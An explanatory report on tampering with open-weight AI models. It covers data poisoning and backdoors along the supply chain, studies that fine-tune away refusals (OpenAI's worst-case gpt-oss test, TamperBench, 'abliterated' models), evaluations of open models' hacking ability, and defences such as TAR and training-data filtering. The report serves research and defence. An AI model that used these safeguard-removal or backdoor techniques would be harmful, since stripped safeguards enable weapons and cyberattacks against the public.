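# Tampering with open-weight AI models and their use in high-stakes settings

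## What open weights are and where they can be changed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Users can run the model on their own computers and change it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama models, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open-weight models tend to cost less than rented ones, they can work without sending data to an outside company, and independent researchers can inspect them.

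The freedom to modify open weights also makes tampering possible. Tampering means any change to the weights, the training data or the accompanying files that defeats a model's safeguards or plants unwanted behaviour in it. Some people worry about how criminals will use a powerful model once it is public. Others worry that the copy they are about to install may have been tampered with, because they want to use it in a high-stakes deployment, where an error or a compromise could kill people, expose secrets or disrupt essential services.

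### Weights and how training sets them

A modern AI model is a network of many simple calculating units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between two of them. During training, software repeatedly shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a very long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that they take up at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Most of the difficulties with tampering arise because nobody can read a list of weights to see what a model will do, as a programmer can with a program's source code.

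The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes two main phases of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, to give it broad knowledge. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in how to behave towards a user. Post-training then makes the base model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen data, such as good answers to questions or a large collection of medical images. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Most developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

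Pretraining takes far more resources than fine-tuning. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning can require very little. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger models. As a result, a great many organisations can alter a leading model that only a few could build.

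Users usually interact with more than the model itself. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The filters are guardrails, meaning safeguards outside the weights, while refusal training is a safeguard inside them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the guardrails, but they have to modify the model to undo refusal training.

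### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the developer's machines, and customers send requests over the internet. Some developers also let customers fine-tune closed models, but through the developer's own service, where the company can monitor the fine-tuning.

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. An open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which parts a developer must release. Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training code, and Llama's licence restricts use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million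 a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

For a buyer worried about tampering, missing training data matters more than the licence terms. Outsiders can search published training data for planted material, but they have to take the developer's word for what is in private data. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. They found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

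Open-weight models are close behind closed ones in ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October.

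### One model's path from training data to daily use

A hypothetical government agency wants a model to summarise sensitive case files and write code for its internal tools. The model has to run on a network isolated from the internet. An open-weight model seems well suited, since the agency can copy the model's files onto its own machines and run it there.

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers. This also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it referred to, inside the company, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes.

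Before the agency's model summarises its first file, it will have passed through many hands.

**Training data.** The developer collects text from across the internet and has data workers clean and label it. Anyone who can put text on a page the developer collects can therefore influence the model a little, and so can a data worker or supplier. Deliberate interference like this is called data poisoning. The developer can filter the text but cannot read all of it. If the agency receives only the weights, it has no training data to examine.

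The developer's staff can change the base model during pretraining, as can whoever runs any computers the developer rents and any intruder who breaks into the training systems. The next holder of the model has almost no way to check what they did. Repeating the training run for comparison would take the data, the code and an enormous budget.

**Safety training.** The developer may do this training itself or leave some of it to contractors who write and grade examples. The next holder can at least test the model by giving it dangerous requests and seeing whether it refuses. Ordinary tests like this can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

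**Publication.** The developer uploads the finished files to a platform. The platform's staff, or anyone who steals the developer's login, might then replace them. Hugging Face found no evidence that the July intruder had tampered with public models. A swapped file is the easiest change on the path to detect if the developer has cryptographically signed the original, because the only check needed is whether the file is still the one the developer signed.

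Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over them. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If the developer of the agency's model discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version, that version will reach the isolated network only when someone carries it there.

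**Third-party copies.** Anyone may download the model, alter it and upload the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 derivatives of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, many of them from outside developers. Most of this activity is useful, but it is hard to track. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,556,240 models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026 and could establish family relationships for only 750,495. Some of the others are presumably originals. Even the known relationships come from the labels and descriptions attached to each upload, and nobody compared the weights to confirm them. If an uploader lies about a model's origin or leaves the field blank, whoever downloads it next will have difficulty tracing it.

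**Compressed versions.** Running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes at least 11 high-end graphics chips, which Solaiman and colleagues price at about $25,000 each. Quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits, reduces that to eight at half the precision, but may lower the model's quality. Wei and colleagues found 124,908 quantized models, and the people who compress models often have no link to the developer. In Longpre and colleagues' leaderboard of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of the total, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. lmstudio-community mainly repackages other developers' models in compressed form.

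An agency with a modest budget would probably use one of these compressed versions. Compression rewrites the whole file, so the result cannot match the developer's signature even if nobody tampered with it, and the agency loses a good way to check the model. If the person who compressed the model also changed something else, that change is one difference among billions. The agency could avoid the problem by downloading the original and compressing it itself.

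**In-house fine-tuning.** The agency may train the model further on its own documents and code. Its staff, its contractors and whoever wrote those documents can all affect the resulting model. If the agency keeps good records, it will know what training took place and who ordered it, which is more than it knows about any earlier stage. It will not learn every effect of the training from those records, however. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe.

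A model's weights don't change when it answers questions. But administrators set the standing instructions, filters and permissions, and any of these can alter what the model does in practice. Solaiman and colleagues observe that an interface can hide the layers between a user and the model, so an employee who sees only a chat window may be unable to tell a change in the model from a change in a filter.

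### Misuse and integrity

The agency's concern on this path is what somebody may already have done to the model it is about to use (the integrity question). People outside the agency worry about what everyone else who downloaded the same model may do with it (the misuse question). Both questions arise because weights are easy to copy and alter, and public debate often treats them as one under the heading of "open model safety".

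Misuse and compromised integrity differ in who wants the model changed. In a case of misuse, the person who alters the model is usually also the person who runs it. A fraudster who removes a model's refusals wants that change and will skip any check that might reveal it. In a case of compromised integrity, the person running the model is the victim and will willingly run every available check. Measures that rely on the holder's cooperation can therefore do a lot to protect an agency from running a tampered model, but they do nothing to stop the fraudster.

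A signature can assure an agency that its model file is the one the developer signed, but a fraudster can download and verify the same file, then start removing its safeguards. Guardrails such as filters don't stop the fraudster either. They work for the agency because it leaves them on, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That seems too strong for casual users, many of whom, as Bengio and colleagues note, lack both the skill and the incentive to remove the safeguards, but it is closer to the truth for a determined attacker.

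Measures against misuse can be just as irrelevant to the agency. A developer may train a model for tamper resistance, which makes undoing its refusals slower and more expensive for the fraudster. This does not help the agency find out whether poisoned data had planted a backdoor before that training began. A developer may also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Metro Libre reported that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the released model solved 81% of the problems on one hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Removing such data limits what a criminal gains from the model, but an agency that wants help finding weaknesses in its own code may also gain less. Nor does the removal help the agency find out who has handled its copy.

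CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. Their makers mostly advertise the removal, but a careless user could still download one of these models, or a derivative whose description no longer mentions it. That user would then have an integrity problem, because they would be running a model they didn't know had been modified.

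Misuse and tampering also require action from different people at different times. Misuse is mainly for the developer, and perhaps a regulator, to address before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. They may try to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Even if they correctly conclude that the release is safe for the world, the agency still has to find out whether the file on its server is the model they assessed.

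## Deciding whether a model's weights are safe to publish

Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to judge in advance what others will do with them. A careful developer assumes that someone will remove the safeguards and measures what the model can do without them. It then compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere and asks whether the evidence is strong enough for an irreversible decision. OpenAI followed an early version of this procedure in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss.

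### What the model can do without its safeguards

Developers have often tested only the version of a model they meant to release, for example by counting how many dangerous requests it refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify that version.

A model's refusals can be inconsistent even when nobody has tampered with them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but when the requests did not sound malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse, since users can also remove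 the refusals.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, put a number on what the refusals hide. They first measure accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. They then measure compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of what a malicious user could get out of the model:

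effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between this figure after someone removes the safeguards and the figure before.

A hypothetical model answers 60% of the knowledge questions correctly. With its safeguards intact, it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, so it scores 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. With the safeguards removed, it complies with 95% and scores 57%. The safety gap is 54 percentage points, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

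Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. With safeguards on, most of the models scored below 5%, so a tester who looked only at the intact versions would have seen almost no difference between a model that fits on a phone and one with 405 billion weights.

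A score of 57% does not mean that the model gives a working answer to 57% of dangerous requests. Each knowledge question has four options, so a model that only guessed would get about 25% right and, at 95% compliance, score nearly 24%. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, though another method left them almost unchanged. The safety gap is a reasonable way to compare two versions of the same model, but a developer needs harder and more realistic tasks to find out whether a model is dangerous.

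### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate such an attack, they applied OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team also trained it to search the web and gave it specialised practice material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the solver breaks a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

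To judge the results, the team used a threshold called High from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that its closed model o3 was below High, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too. The team also tested three rival open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what they could already do.

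In biology, the modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On another set of tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

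OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

This was a much more serious test than counting refusals, but its cybersecurity result is a poor guide to anything released since. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. Extra training on hacking did not fix them, but better general-purpose agents could.

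Wallace and colleagues list other reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they probably overstated the contribution of gpt-oss, because they did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, which made those models look weaker. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision about its own product.

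### Kimi K3 and the tests that followed

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, the leading US models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24.4%. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

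The other test was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, a result that the averages hide and that should worry a network administrator most. The best closed model had succeeded in seven out of ten, but an attacker who can run K3 privately can keep trying. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open, so it is weak evidence of what K3 could do against a well-protected network. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

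K3's clear deficit made its release look less alarming, but OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to hack, and the two institutes did not report doing the same with K3. The institutes' results are for K3 more or less as Moonshot supplied it. They also had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

Later tests have mostly found a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran K3 on its own servers and gave it a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved by the end of 2025. K3 became the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve one. It solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real systems, and the best closed models still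 had a clear lead on those tasks.

In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 trailed only two of the models Z.ai tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it beat both at finding known vulnerabilities. In October Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose security fixes can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

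### Does the marginal-risk argument hold up?

The usual argument for publishing a capable model despite its risks is that the marginal risk is low, because attackers can already get something about as good. One more model would then add little harm, and withholding it would mainly hurt legitimate users. This argument is sound in some cases, but it depends on several premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

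**Attackers can already get something as good.** Whether this is true depends largely on which models count as available. K3 was 44 points behind the leading US models on ExploitBench, but only about six points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was already on public sale and had scored 38.1% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, as GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between them.

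A closed model is also a questionable baseline. CAISI got that 38.1% with Anthropic's system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anthropic can also watch for misuse and ban accounts. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as their biology baseline, reasoning that attackers might get similar help by tricking the public version. That is a fair upper limit on such help, but a developer who wants to know what publication adds should give more weight to the open-weight models people have already downloaded.

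**Test scores can leave out things that matter to an attacker.** Two models with the same score can differ in price. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two, but someone with many weak targets might still prefer about seventy attempts with it to one with Opus 4.5. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only test scores and left out factors such as how easy a model is to run or fine-tune.

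**Small additions each do little harm, but they accumulate.** Suppose each new release raises the best open-weight score on a hacking test by four points. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, because it is measured against the previous release, but after ten releases the score is 40 points higher. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared within about two months, each better at hacking than the last.

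Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In practice, a developer would set a level of capability above which it will not publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done. Moonshot adopted a version of this for Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed hacking data from the model's training. It told reporters that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. But if that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot's limit will rise every time another developer releases a stronger closed model.

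The claim that withholding the model would protect nobody is the strongest part of the argument for publishing when equivalent weights are already on thousands of computers. A developer who holds back a near-copy of a published model gives up the benefits of release and prevents almost no harm. The claim is much weaker when an equivalent is only expected. The prospect of someone else publishing one within months is a reason to think the capability will spread, but withholding the model gives defenders those months to prepare.

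AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws and fix them before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. AISI found that open-weight models released in 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, which makes waiting more attractive than a simple comparison of risks and benefits would suggest. A developer that waits out of too much caution loses some months of use but can publish later, while one that publishes by mistake can do very little about it. The tools around a model also improve after release, so a test on release day can miss what people will get out of the same weights a year later.

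Z.ai took a small step in this direction. Axios reported that it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, while selected security partners used the model under supervision. Two weeks may be enough for a well-staffed software project to fix its worst flaws, but it leaves little time for everyone who then has to install the fixes.

### Does wide access favour defenders?

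Even a model that adds real danger might be worth publishing if it helps defenders more than attackers. This became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) came out on 24 July, and by early August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days of its publication.

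The signatories concede that open weights carry risks. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many independent teams will find and fix more problems than a few companies can. They add that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure.

Amodei does not want a ban either, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and says testing should settle the question.

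Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The signatories have a good case in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and a defender who finds one first can fix it for everyone who installs the update. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. Open weights also let defenders analyze material that closed models refuse to process, as Hugging Face did when its systems were broken into in July.

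The best reply is that finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the fix is installed. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how a fix can help attackers by revealing where to look before users have updated, even though Firefox updates are relatively easy to install. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, answers that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

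Publishing an open-weight model that is good at hacking may help some organisations and harm others. A software company with its own security staff would probably benefit, while a hospital with old equipment and nobody to patch it would probably be worse off. A developer can give security teams supervised access before publishing the weights, which would help the software company and delay the risk to the hospital.

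The signatories' argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, and biology is a harder case for them. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped Covid-19 vaccines into use. Vaccines can't be distributed within days, as software patches can.

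Experiments give this worry some support. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These abilities are still a long way from producing a weapon, and the findings do not separate the effect of open weights from that of AI models in general.

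The best argument for open weights in biology is that universities and small laboratories can adapt the models to their own work, and that releasing a model adds little risk if it is no better than those already available. This was roughly true of gpt-oss in 2025. The argument is much weaker for the first open-weight model that can guide a novice through the difficult parts of making a biological weapon, because researchers who need that ability could use it under supervision, and an attacker needs it only once.

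### Documented misuse

The clearest public case is a 2026 attack on Taiwan's government discovered by the Israeli security company Dream. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI models, and that their system corrected its mistakes and adapted during the operation. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reported that from their first foothold the hackers reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, suppliers of government IT and a government email system. On 13 August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack but did not publicly blame any state.

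It is less clear how much open *weights* contributed. Tenable describes a system built on two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and Axios also refers to open-source agents. An agent program gives a model tools and keeps it working through a task, and it can often run on a closed model as well as an open one. CyberScoop's wording does suggest that the hackers used open models. But a developer cannot tell from this case whether hackers limited to closed models would have failed or just paid more.

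Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of hackers using its services, and the July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models. These cases are easier to document because the company can see what its customers ask for. Nobody else can see what an attacker asks a model running on their own computer, and investigators may find the damage without learning which model helped to cause it. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose makers advertise that they have removed the refusals, but that number doesn't show how many people use them to do harm.

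## Building safeguards that survive modification

Developers who publish a model's weights want its safeguards to keep working after someone modifies it. Refusal training, the usual safeguard inside the weights, does this badly because it teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge without removing any of it. Researchers have tried making refusals harder to undo, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can delete. Filtering the training data has the best evidence so far, at least for biology.

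### Why refusals are easy to undo

Pretraining teaches a model a great deal about viruses and software flaws before refusal training begins. Refusal training then rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests but not for forgetting this knowledge, so the model can meet the training goal with a fairly small change, by learning to recognise such requests and turn them down.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has, so a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden ability back. This fits Dombrowski and colleagues' measurements of the safety gap, in which removing a model's safeguards hardly changed how many knowledge questions it got right.

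Someone who holds the weights therefore only has to undo the model's safeguards, not teach it about weapons, which would take data and expertise. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few harmful examples were enough to undo them.

### TamperBench

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against this kind of tampering, but each team tended to choose its own attacks and measure of success. In their survey of open technical problems, Casper and colleagues noted that developers of defences often reported that their models resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. When other teams attacked the best of these models, the defences lasted only several hundred steps.

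Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that everyone could use the same test. They ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added a defence. The test includes six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one attack that interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs. For each combination of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging. A real attacker can also try many settings, so a defence that stops only some of them offers little protection.

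The test measures a modified model's harmfulness with StrongREJECT and its general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. StrongREJECT scores each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 50% had to score at least 45% afterward.

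This rule matters because when the researchers ignored ability and looked only for the most harmful-sounding result, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state will agree to almost anything but probably can't help anyone do it.

Even with the rule in place, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. All six kinds of malicious fine-tuning produced high scores, averaging between 0.76 and 0.84. Using more computation gained an attacker little. Adjusting all of a model's weights gave an average of 0.82, while training a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation, gave 0.81.

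Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of trials, the same attack reached 0.83 on the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 0.93 on the one with 70 billion. The ordinary post-training that developers do before release had no consistent effect either. It seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models slightly easier, apparently because the post-trained Llama models gave better answers once they complied.

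StrongREJECT does not measure whether an answer would work in a laboratory, and most of these models are too small to be much use to a serious attacker. But the results are strong evidence about refusals, and a developer should assume that anyone can remove them from a published model and still have a capable model.

### Training for tamper resistance

The most direct response is to rehearse the attack during safety training. A method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, repeatedly simulates a short burst of harmful fine-tuning and measures how harmful the model has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. To stop the model from losing its other skills along the way, TAR minimises two quantities at once:

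total loss = harm remaining after the simulated attack + λ × loss of ordinary ability

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much weight ordinary ability gets. A low value may produce a model that resists tampering but is incompetent, and a high value may leave a competent model easy to tamper with.

Another method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that changes that make harmful answers more likely also make ordinary answers worse. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to give harmful answers should then end up with a useless model. Circuit breaking, a third method, scrambles the internal activity that dangerous material triggers, so that the model can't use its knowledge of that material.

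TAR resisted tampering best of the five defended models in TamperBench, but it greatly reduced the model's ability. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Before any attack, its exam score was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. CRL, a defence that builds on circuit breaking, preserved the model's ability but hardly protected it, with a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.87 against 0.88 for the undefended model.

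Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would achieve on questions with up to ten options. The malicious attacks still brought these models' average harmfulness to 0.70 or more. Four other defences changed average harmfulness after the attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

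These results are a little unfair because several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried a limited attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model, because the company can limit the training and inspect the data. Nobody can impose those limits on a person who has downloaded the weights. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in this comparison.

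*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reported that two well-known attacks that need little compute and no fine-tuning raised the success rate against TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Both defences try to make harmful fine-tuning fail, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can reach it in other ways.

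### Filtering the training data

If a model never learns the dangerous material, an attacker has nothing to uncover. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They trained one model on all of the data and the others on versions filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

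The filter had to use little computing per document because the data contained hundreds of millions of documents. A language model first compiled a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 biology papers, and simple software searched every document for them. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of the terms to need review, so the filter kept them. A small AI model then read the rest and rejected those that seemed dangerous. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total, including a lot of material that was presumably harmless.

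The standard test, WMDP-Bio, is an imperfect measure of what the models had learned, because someone who always picked the longest of the four options would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

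O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over roughly 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Earlier defences had given way within several hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over them.

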